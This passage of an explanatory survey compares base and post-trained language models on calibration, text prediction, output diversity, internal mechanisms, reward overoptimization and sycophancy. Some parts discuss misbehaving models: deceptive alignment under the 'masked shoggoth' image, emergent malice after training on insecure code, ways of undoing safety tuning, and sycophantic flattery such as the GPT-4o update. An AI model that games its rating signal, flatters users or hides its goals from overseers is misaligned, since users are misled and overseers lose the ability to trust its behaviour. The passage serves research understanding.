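Choosing a good temperature normally requires questions with known answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, instead used the base model as the reference to choose a single temperature for every question. Changing only this number cut the tuned Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error on MMLU from 10.8% to 2.9%. A temperature fitted to the correct answers cut it to 1.5%. Matching the base model's final probabilities on every question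 reduced the error only to 10.3%, so Luo and colleagues also compared how the two models' predictions develop from layer to layer.

Multiple-choice questions are a convenient case, since the options are fixed. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, looked at open questions. They had a tuned model write an answer and then compared two estimates of confidence in it: the average probability that the tuned model gave to the tokens of the answer, and the average that its base model gave to the same tokens. The answer is identical in both cases, so accuracy can't explain any difference. These are the calibration errors on two sets of factual questions:

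| Tuned model | TriviaQA: own confidence | TriviaQA: base model's confidence | Natural Questions: own confidence | Natural Questions: base model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

The base model is better calibrated on every dataset, though still poorly calibrated on Natural Questions. Part of the tuned model's apparent miscalibration may come from the measure, which averages confidence over all the words in an answer. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", only the last word carries the answer, but the wording around it also counts toward the average. Tuned models give their own phrasing very high probabilities, so they would look overconfident by this measure even if they gave the answer itself a low probability. Tan and colleagues also tested Olmo 2 after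 different stages of post-training and found it worse calibrated than the base model each time, so RLHF is not the only cause.

### Predicting text and producing it

Base models are trained only to predict text, and this is the task at which tuned models fall furthest behind them. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions tuned on human preferences. The comparison used perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log(probability of the actual next token). A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

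The tuned models had higher perplexity on all nine collections of text, including news stories and scientific papers that appeared after the models did. More surprisingly, they were also worse at predicting conversations with chat assistants, which are close to what they were tuned for.

Overconfidence would also raise perplexity, so the higher perplexity could be the calibration problem again. Li and colleagues therefore ran a test that depends only on the order of the model's guesses, which a change of temperature can't affect. The model has to predict the last word of a story passage, and its score is the number of wrong tokens it ranks above the right one.

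| Llama 2 | Last word right, base → tuned | Average wrong guesses, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 68.4% → 56.7% | 7.6 → 10.0 |
| 70B | 67.6% → 66.5% | 6.2 → 8.6 |

The larger model's first guess was right nearly as often after tuning as before, but when it was wrong, the correct word ranked lower than it had before. So tuning changed the models' ranking of words as well as their confidence.

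Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection. The tuned models generally didn't catch up with their base models. They would be expected to catch up if they had merely stopped predicting documents by default, so this is the best evidence in the section that tuning can remove an ability. The evidence is limited because the base models started ahead and received the same extra training, and the experiment doesn't establish whether more training would have closed the gap. Li and colleagues say only that recovering the ability isn't trivial.

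Tuned models predict their own writing very well. On text it had written itself, a tuned model gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. To find out why this text was so predictable, Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and aligned them with software that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. A tuned model's answers to the same prompt shared long passages, word for word and in the same order, with freer text in between. Li and colleagues call these passages anchor spans. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of a tuned model's answers to a prompt. The base model's answers did not share passages in this way, even after the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both models used a similar variety of phrases overall.

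Anchor spans, the familiar passages that a model keeps returning to, may help it write coherent long answers. A base model draws each token from all the plausible next tokens, and one bad draw can send the rest of the text off course. If the chance of a bad draw is 1 in 1,000 per token, a 1,000-token answer stays on course only 37% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, the figure is 90%. Returning to familiar passages reduces the number of risky draws.

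From this, Li and colleagues argue for a basic trade-off between predicting and acting. A good predictor has to reflect all the uncertainty in what people write, while a good agent has to make its own next steps predictable. The two jobs do call for different probabilities, but I am less convinced of the trade-off, because a single model could give either set depending on which job it has been told to do. Li and colleagues reply that a model of fixed size must divide its capacity between the two. That may be true, but none of their experiments varies the capacity, and the loss in picking the last word was much smaller at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion. The InstructGPT remedy also suggests that a model can keep more of its ability to predict text if training continues to reward prediction.

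### Variety

Anchor spans are one sign of a wider loss of variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked this loss across the 7B Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. The Think models learn to reason at length before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

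| Line of models | Change after SFT | Change after DPO | Change after reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety. Models lose most of this variety when they learn to imitate example answers, before any preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep drop in the Think models to data from only two teacher models. DPO, the stage closest to RLHF, removed much more variety from the Instruct models than from the Think models, but the Instruct models had more left at that point. Researchers who compared only the base model with the finished assistant could easily have attributed the whole loss to preference tuning.

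Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, less than 10% of the loss remained, which means the models had mostly lost variety in their wrong answers. In mathematics 57% to 64% of the loss remained, and on instructions with checkable constraints 83% did.

Tuning narrows the range of a model's outputs, which limits what users gain from asking repeatedly. On grade-school word problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. The Think model had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time on a single attempt, against 56% for the base model. The narrowing has a clearer drawback in fiction. An AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time,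 but the tuned models' 16 stories for a prompt amounted to about 2.6 distinct ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't restore the lost variety. Their main evidence is that it didn't return when they made the Think models answer without reasoning first. That rules out the reasoning format as the cause, but users can try other changes. For example, they can ask for five different stories in a single prompt, and the experiment doesn't test whether a tuned model could supply them.

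### Resemblance to people

Psychologists have begun to use language models as stand-ins for human participants, and base models also do better than tuned models at this. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, May 2026) compares base and tuned models on transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. A model reads the instructions and everything a participant has done so far, and researchers record the probability it gives to the participant's next response.

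Nearly every post-trained model predicted people less well than its base model. Binz and colleagues measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the data. The average d was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images. By convention, even 0.2 is a small effect. But the gap has grown from 0.02 for instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to 0.16 for Qwen3.5, while the base models have improved.

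Overconfidence could account for some of this. If 70% of people press one key and a model gives that key a probability of 70%, its average loss is 0.61. If the model gives it 99%, the loss rises to 1.39, even though its top choice is the same. Binz and colleagues therefore also counted how often each model's top choice matched the participant's. The post-trained models also did worse on this measure, so overconfidence isn't the whole explanation.

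They also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier collection of experiments. Fine-tuning made it better at predicting people's responses in experiments it hadn't trained on, with an average d of 0.28. So further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. The effect depends on what the training rewards, and reproducing people's reasoning errors would make an assistant worse.

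A tuned model may also be doing the task itself, while the researchers are scoring how well it predicts a participant's responses. When a transcript includes an instruction such as "judge whether this is an English word", a model trained to follow instructions may give the correct judgement, where a base model predicts the participant's. Adding details such as the participant's age and nationality made almost no difference for either kind of model, but adding them doesn't instruct a model to predict mistakes.

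### Lost abilities and changed defaults

The short-instruction test for base models also works in reverse. If one fixed setting or instruction brings a tuned model back to its base model's level, only a default has changed. If none does, the ability may be gone, or the researchers may not have found the right instruction. By this standard, the differences sort roughly as follows:

| Difference | Most likely reading | Test |
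|---|---|---|
| Individual exam questions lost | Mostly unresolved | Ask each one many times, in several formats |
| Overconfidence on multiple choice | Changed default | One temperature for all questions, which removed most of it |
| Less variety | Partly fewer mistakes, otherwise unresolved | Ask for several different answers at once and count the correct ones |
| Less human-like predictions | Unresolved | An instruction to predict the participant, mistakes included |
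| Worse text prediction | Probably some lost ability | Speed of relearning |

Li and colleagues retrained only tuned and base models, which can reveal a gap between them but not how much of the ability remains after tuning. The last test also needs a third model, one that had never predicted text as well as the base model. If the tuned model regained the base model's level after 1,000 documents and the third model took a million, tuning would have left nearly all of the ability in place and disturbed only how the model used it. If both took about the same number, the tuned model would have been relearning the lost part of the skill from scratch, and the first claim would be false for text prediction.

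## What changes inside the network

Researchers can also compare the weights and internal states of a base model and its tuned version to tell whether tuning removed an ability or only changed the model's default behavior. Much of this work bears on the popular view that a chat assistant is a character produced by a network that is still the original text predictor.

### The assistant as a character

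In September 2022 a pseudonymous essayist called Janus described a base model as a simulator of its training text, according to Lambert's summary in *What's With the Shoggoths?*. On this account, the model generates the characters in its output, but none of them is its own identity. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* retells an example from the essay in which a user asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The first time, the model was only completing a text about the question. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots in related terms, as role play.

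Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They cite some odd side effects of training as evidence. For example, when researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code.

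The request might matter because it changes how strongly insecure code suggests malice. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious, and that a malicious programmer leaves a security hole in half of all tasks, while a well-meaning one does so in 1 of 1,000. One insecure answer then raises the probability of malice to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83%. If the user asked for insecure code, both programmers would write it, so the probability stays at 1%.

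The best-known image of this idea, the shoggoth, is less neutral. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters from a 1931 story by H. P. Lovecraft, bred as servants, that later rebelled. In December 2022 a social-media user, TetraspaceWest, drew GPT-3 as a shoggoth, and GPT-3 with RLHF as the same creature holding up a small smiley-face mask. A version from February 2023 labelled the creature as pretraining, a human face as supervised fine-tuning and the smiley as RLHF.

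Marks and colleagues describe two views of how the network relates to the Assistant character. On the "masked shoggoth" view, the network has aims of its own and only playacts the Assistant. On the "operating system" view, the network has no aims and runs the Assistant as a simulation. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. Lambert records a suggestion that there may be only masks, with no real identity underneath, and the writer Gwern's reply that masks don't compute, so something beneath them has to do the acting. Gwern is right, but that something could be arithmetic with no aims.

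### What the image leaves to test

Apart from the monster imagery, describing RLHF as a wrapper amounts to two claims about the network: that the machinery for the old behaviour is still there, and that the change that produced the new behaviour is small. Neither claim implies hidden aims, since both would also be true of a calculator with tape over its square-root key.

*The Relationship between RLHF and AI Psychology*, a forum post, objects to the idea of RLHF as a mask. It argues that a model's internal processes produce its behaviour, so training that changes the behaviour must also change those processes. In the comments, the author concedes that this narrows down the possible mechanisms without identifying one, but expects a model that consistently behaves well to continue doing so. A commenter asks why training wouldn't strengthen a character with the opposite of the intended goals,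 and cites research on models that learn the wrong goal from correct feedback.

A change in outputs does require a change in the network, as the objection says, but very different mechanisms can produce outputs that get the same ratings. Suppose raters want a warning on every question about a dangerous dose of medicine. One model could learn to work out whether the dose is dangerous, while another could learn to react to certain words. If the two would respond differently to one prompt in 100,000, a training run with 31,000 prompts has a 73% chance of including none of those prompts. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* connects the masked shoggoth to a more worrying case, deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues its own objectives while behaving well in training and tests. Ratings can't rule this out if the model behaves just as an aligned model would wherever it is rated.

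### Suppressing toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the machinery behind one unwanted behaviour, toxic language, in the small model GPT-2 medium. Each of its 24 layers has 4,096 neurons in its feed-forward part. If x is the model's internal state at some point in the text, these neurons together add

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

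The vectors kᵢ and vᵢ are fixed weights, and the function f stays near zero for negative inputs. Neuron i is therefore active when the state points roughly in the direction of kᵢ, and it then pushes the state along vᵢ. Some vᵢ make swear words and insults more likely.

Lee and colleagues tuned the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.21. The weights barely changed, and the vectors that promote swearing were almost the same as before. Small shifts across the layers had changed the state x so that it activated the neurons behind those vectors less. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text without removing it, and they restored the old behaviour by reactivating the same vectors.

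The bypass turned out to explain only a small part of the effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, took four models and set chosen neurons to the activations they have after DPO, leaving everything else untuned. These are the resulting toxicity scores:

| Model | Before DPO | 256 most toxic neurons changed | All neurons that became less toxic changed | After DPO |
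|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The most toxic neurons account for 24% of the reduction in toxicity from direct preference optimization (DPO) in GPT-2 and about 3% in Llama. The rest comes from small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons contributed less to toxicity, while the others contributed more. Adjusting only the neurons that contributed less can therefore reduce toxicity more than DPO does, as it did in two of the models.

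The network's old mechanisms survive, but the new behaviour isn't a separate part that someone could remove. A simple rule can still imitate it. Yang and colleagues adjusted neurons according to how closely their vectors aligned with a direction for toxicity, without changing any weights. In Llama this matched DPO's toxicity score of 0.241, though the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences then shared fewer words with the originals. Judged by whether a small fixed change can reproduce its effect, DPO altered what Llama tends to write but not what it is able to write.

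Other kinds of tuning may make more concentrated changes. Yang and colleagues cite a study of synthetic tasks in which fine-tuning produced "wrappers", localised changes in the later layers, and another study in which pruning 3% of the parameters undid a model's safety training. The toxicity experiments are a narrow test of RLHF because software generated the preference pairs and the goal was to suppress a behaviour rather than improve an ability.

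### Information that the answers don't use

Truth judgements are a better test of whether tuning adds an ability. In the experiments with negated statements, Laubrock paired true statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", with false counterparts. The table shows how often a model scores a random true statement above a random false one, converted from the study's sensitivity measure. Guessing would give 50%. A probe is a linear classifier trained on the model's internal states.

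| Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | After SFT | Final model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | about 100% | 27% | about 100% | about 100% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 100% | 71% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 4B | about 100% | 52% | not released | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | about 100% | 92% | not released | about 100% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | about 100% | about 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
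| Qwen3 8B | about 100% | about 100% | not released | about 100% |

(The Gemma base models mostly didn't reply with "True" or "False" at all, so their base scores are less reliable.)

Apertus did worse than chance, which suggests that its answers followed the wrong signal. Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to negated versions. In the base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2, the probe misclassified most of them. It had learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe classified most negated statements correctly.

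To find where the repair happens, Laubrock ran one version of a model and pasted in internal states from another version at chosen tokens. When the SFT model's states were pasted into the base model halfway up the network, at only the few tokens after the statement, where the prompt asks for a one-word answer, the base models judged as well as the SFT models. In Apertus, pasting in the states of the statement itself had no effect at that depth. This fits the idea that tuning changes how a model reads out what it represents. But in OLMo 2, pasting in the statement's own states a few layers lower produced 82% of the repair, so SFT had also changed how that model represents a negated statement.

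Tuning can also make the read-out worse. The same models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes on the internal states ordered about 83% of pairs correctly for short chat messages and over 99% for textbook summaries. The models' answers were often near or below chance, and they were worse after post-training in 14 of 18 comparisons. On the textbook summaries, Apertus fell from 62% to 49% after SFT and stayed there through the later reinforcement-learning and preference stages. Where developers had released a checkpoint for each stage, most of the change came with SFT, so RLHF explains little of the improvement in some judgements or the decline in others.

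Changing only the lowest quarter of the network was enough to ruin the judgement, so this damage wasn't confined to a thin layer near the output. Laubrock put the first 8 layers of the tuned Apertus under the upper 24 layers of the base model, and the combination ordered only 36% of the textbook pairs correctly. That is worse than either original model, so combining the layers must have had some effect of its own.

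Laubrock then tested whether training data determines the direction of the read-out. Five versions of OLMo 2 shared a base model and the same 20,000 training conversations. One was also trained on about 2,000 news articles correctly labeled as human or AI writing. On separate newspaper texts, that version ordered 94% of pairs correctly, against 48% for the version without extra examples. On chat messages, the figures were 34% and 51%. Its answers on individual chats tracked the output of a probe that Laubrock had fitted to news in the base model. The training had apparently taught the model to use a signal it already had, even on chat messages, where that signal pointed the wrong way.

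The authorship probes may be weak support for the first claim. A classifier that only counted words judged authorship equally well, so the probes may show little more than that the texts contain usable clues. The truth judgements are stronger evidence that the base models already had the knowledge, because counting words won't reveal which country Bokaro is in.

### How many weights change

If tuning only redirects what is already in the model, one might expect it to change few weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after tuning. Reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged. DPO left 81% unchanged in the 8B Tülu 3 model and 95% in the 70B one. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

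How many weights change seems to depend less on the algorithm than on the training text. SFT on a model's own successful answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO without earlier SFT on similar text left only about 7% unchanged. A model needs less adjustment to learn from text it was already likely to write. The KL penalty made almost no difference under GRPO, which left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

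The count also depends on rounding. Models usually run on weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps between two and three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that in RLVR about 99% of weights receive a training signal at each step, yet about 99% look the same after rounding. A weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size before its rounded value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, or around 26 typical steps of 0.000003 in the same direction. Training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which these small steps add up, so a weight that looks unchanged may be partway to its next rounded value.

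Mukherjee and colleagues counted any difference below 0.00001 as no change, although the spacing between bfloat16 numbers depends on their size. In *The Path Not Taken* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues corrected for this on newer models and found that RLVR left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent stability disappeared. They don't think rounding is the whole explanation, because separate runs from the same starting model tended to change the same regions of the network, even with different data and algorithms.

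Even an exact count of the changed weights would be a poor measure of how much the model's function has changed. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the 19% of weights that DPO changed come to about 1.5 billion, which is more than the smallest InstructGPT model has in total. At 16 bits each, they take up 3 gigabytes. Size alone would rule out a new skill in an update of 100 parameters, but not in one this large.

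The changes are also spread out. Mukherjee and colleagues found them in nearly every weight matrix, and the updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it can shift a layer's output, so these updates can shift it in almost any direction.

Small changes to the weights also add up. Suppose the score of a possible next token is computed by multiplying each of 4,096 internal values, all 1 or −1, by its weight and adding the results. Training then moves a fifth of the weights, about 819, by 0.005 each in the direction that raises the score. The score rises by 819 × 0.005 ≈ 4.1, which multiplies the token's odds by about 60.

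Changing a single weight could sometimes reverse a model's answers. If a model's answer were one weight times an internal signal that is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, moving that weight from −0.1 to 0.1 would turn a model that is always wrong into one that is always right. Reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, would change nearly every stored number in that layer without changing the model's outputs.

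## What human ratings reward

RLHF makes a model produce more of whatever led raters to choose one answer over another. A rater's choice may depend on a social norm, what the user wants, what is good for the user, or what is true. Often one answer satisfies all four, but sometimes no single answer does.

Suppose a woman with $40,000 in savings wants to put it all into her brother's restaurant. She is worried and asks a chatbot whether she should, hoping to hear yes. The restaurant has a 30% chance of paying back five times her money and a 70% chance of losing all of it.

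| What the rating tracks | The answer it favours |
|---|---|
| A social norm | An assistant shouldn't give personal financial advice, so she should see a licensed adviser |
| Her wish | Her brother is lucky to have her, and she should trust her instincts |
| Her interest | She should put in $5,000 at most and keep the rest for emergencies |
| The truth | The restaurant will probably fail, but the average return is 50% |

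The odds alone don't settle what she should do. A rich investor with a hundred separate offers like this one could sensibly take a small stake in each, but she has only one offer and would probably lose everything. If she invests $5,000 instead, she ends up with either $35,000 or $60,000.

A rater who spends a minute comparing answers can see which is polite and which is comforting. Checking the odds takes longer, and judging what is in the user's interest requires facts about her life that the rater may not have. The user has those facts, but she also wants to hear yes.

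Developers try to cover several of these targets at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and for whether users like them. The company weights each signal, so an answer that users like a lot can outscore a more accurate one.

A small β can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty, as with the replies to the nervous speaker. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the comforting answer to the careful one, and the model starts out giving each half the time. With β = 0.1, the tuned model gives the comforting answer 98% of the time.

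### Why pushing on the score eventually backfires

A reward model only approximates its raters' choices. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised heavily against that approximation. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each small reward model and measured the results with the large one's score, which they called the gold score.

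As optimisation went on, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.4, it looks like this:

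| KL divergence from the starting model | 0 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | about 0 |

At a divergence of 150, the gain is gone, and further training would leave the model worse than when it started. Best-of-N sampling follows a slightly different curve, d · (a − b · d). Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

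Part of the shortfall is ordinary noise. A reward model's score combines an answer's quality with some error, so the top-scoring answers are partly those whose scores were raised by error. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, on average half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. This noise slows improvement in the gold score but can't make it fall.

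Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to favor length without limit, and the language model will then write answers far longer than any rater would want. The same could happen with reassurance. If the kinder answers in the data were also the more careful ones, the reward model may learn to reward kindness instead of care, and further training could then make answers kinder without making them more careful.

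In these experiments, the KL penalty stopped the model earlier on the same curve without improving the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Overoptimization also occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO-style methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

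Collecting more ratings improves results, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves for a simplified setting that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the developer allows the model to diverge from its starting point. Once K passes log M, further divergence brings no more real improvement. Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100 million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

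Both studies measure the gap between a reward model and its rater. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out a further gap, between what raters choose and what people want. A reward model that predicted every rater perfectly would still give a higher score to telling the woman to trust her instincts if most raters chose that answer.

### Karpathy's comparison with Go

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy drew a harsher conclusion in *RLHF is just barely RL*, a post on X from August 2024. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Go against itself, with winning as the reward, until it could beat the best human players. Karpathy imagined training it with RLHF instead. People would choose the board position they liked better from each pair they were shown. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would be trained to imitate this "vibe check", and AlphaGo would learn to play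 moves that lead to positions the reward model scores highly.

Karpathy gives two reasons why this would fail. A position that looks good to people may be a losing one, and training would soon find bizarre positions that the reward model happened to score highly. He says the same thing happens with language models if RLHF runs for too long, and an assistant may start to answer prompts with "The the the the the the". Developers therefore have to stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, whereas AlphaGo could keep improving.

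Karpathy still thinks RLHF is worth doing. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips, but they can pick the best of several. A model can therefore learn things from their choices that it couldn't learn from their demonstrations.

Lambert defends RLHF against the related complaint that it only changes style. He argues that style is part of what people value in a text, and that a good retelling of known material can become a bestseller. In his example, Tülu 3 70B answered a question about RLHF in four plain paragraphs before preference tuning. Afterwards, it gave similar information at greater length, with numbered points and headings. Lambert concedes that developers can focus too much on style. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2023 that DPO had improved its models' human ratings but lowered their benchmark scores.

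Karpathy's first objection is strong for questions whose answers don't depend on what anyone thinks of them, such as whether a Go position is winning or how likely a restaurant is to fail. It is much weaker for jokes. A joke that nobody finds funny has failed, so people's reactions are close to the real goal. His second objection applies even to jokes, since a reward model can be wrong about what people will laugh at. Style can also matter to a user's interests, because the woman with the savings may stop reading a cold answer before she gets to the advice.

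Karpathy also wrote that nobody had yet convincingly run real reinforcement learning on a language model at scale in an open domain. That has changed for mathematics and code. Willison (2025) quotes a December 2025 review in which Karpathy describes RLVR as the new major stage of training. One of his earlier examples of a task without an objective reward was rewriting Java code in Python, which unit tests can check. His other examples included summarising an article and telling a joke, which still have no objective reward.

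### Sycophancy

Ratings that favour what users want to hear over what is true are likely to produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they need to hear something else. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a set of human ratings published by Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points.

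Sharma and colleagues then compared answers that agreed with the user to answers that corrected the user on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

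The study doesn't establish that RLHF creates sycophancy, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Only some forms of sycophancy increased during that stage. When the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three forms they measured declined.

Agreement is also often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account by labelling whether each user's claim deserved agreement. They compared three sets of ratings:

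| Ratings | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right. Where users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. The way each project collected its ratings may explain some of this difference. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to imagine that they had written the requests. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values.

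Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple account in which raters like flattery and models learn it from them. That seems right about the raters, but a small preference among raters can still have a large effect on the model. Excluding ties, HH-RLHF's raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, and with a weak KL penalty, a 60% majority is enough to make a model give the preferred kind of answer 98% of the time. The effect depends heavily on whether the reward model learns to distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement or just learns to score agreement highly.

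On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

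Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it before release liked it, and the company followed the users' judgment. Their approval was a poor guide to what was good for them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. But OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, so it is only weak evidence about any one signal.

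Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced sycophancy through 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages. In one test case, a user has put peanuts in cookies for a friend because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then disagrees, and the model gives a second verdict. The researchers measure yielding as how often the model changes its verdict after the user disagrees, minus how often it does so after a neutral remark.

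Most model lineages yielded before any post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, the measure of yielding rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when data containing instructions entered a late stage of pretraining. Yielding typically rose or fell by about 11 points between the base model and the finished one.

Post-training mostly decided which questions a model yields on. In the peanut case, the user's disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, and from 49% to 60% for Meta's own Instruct model, which is built from the same Llama 3.1 8B base. Huang and Cai also tried to predict which questions a finished model would yield on from other checkpoints, after allowing for how each one answers without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, the checkpoint from its own preference tuning removed 85% of the remaining error, while the best other model from the same base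 removed 19%.

These results are compatible with the first claim, because yielding to a user is a behaviour and not an ability, but they undercut the practical advice people draw from it. A developer who had carefully measured sycophancy in the base model would still know very little about which questions the assistant will get wrong under pressure. The study can't show how much of this is due to preference tuning as a method, because each stage also introduced new data. Some of the changed verdicts were improvements, because the researchers planted wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

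### Approval without correctness

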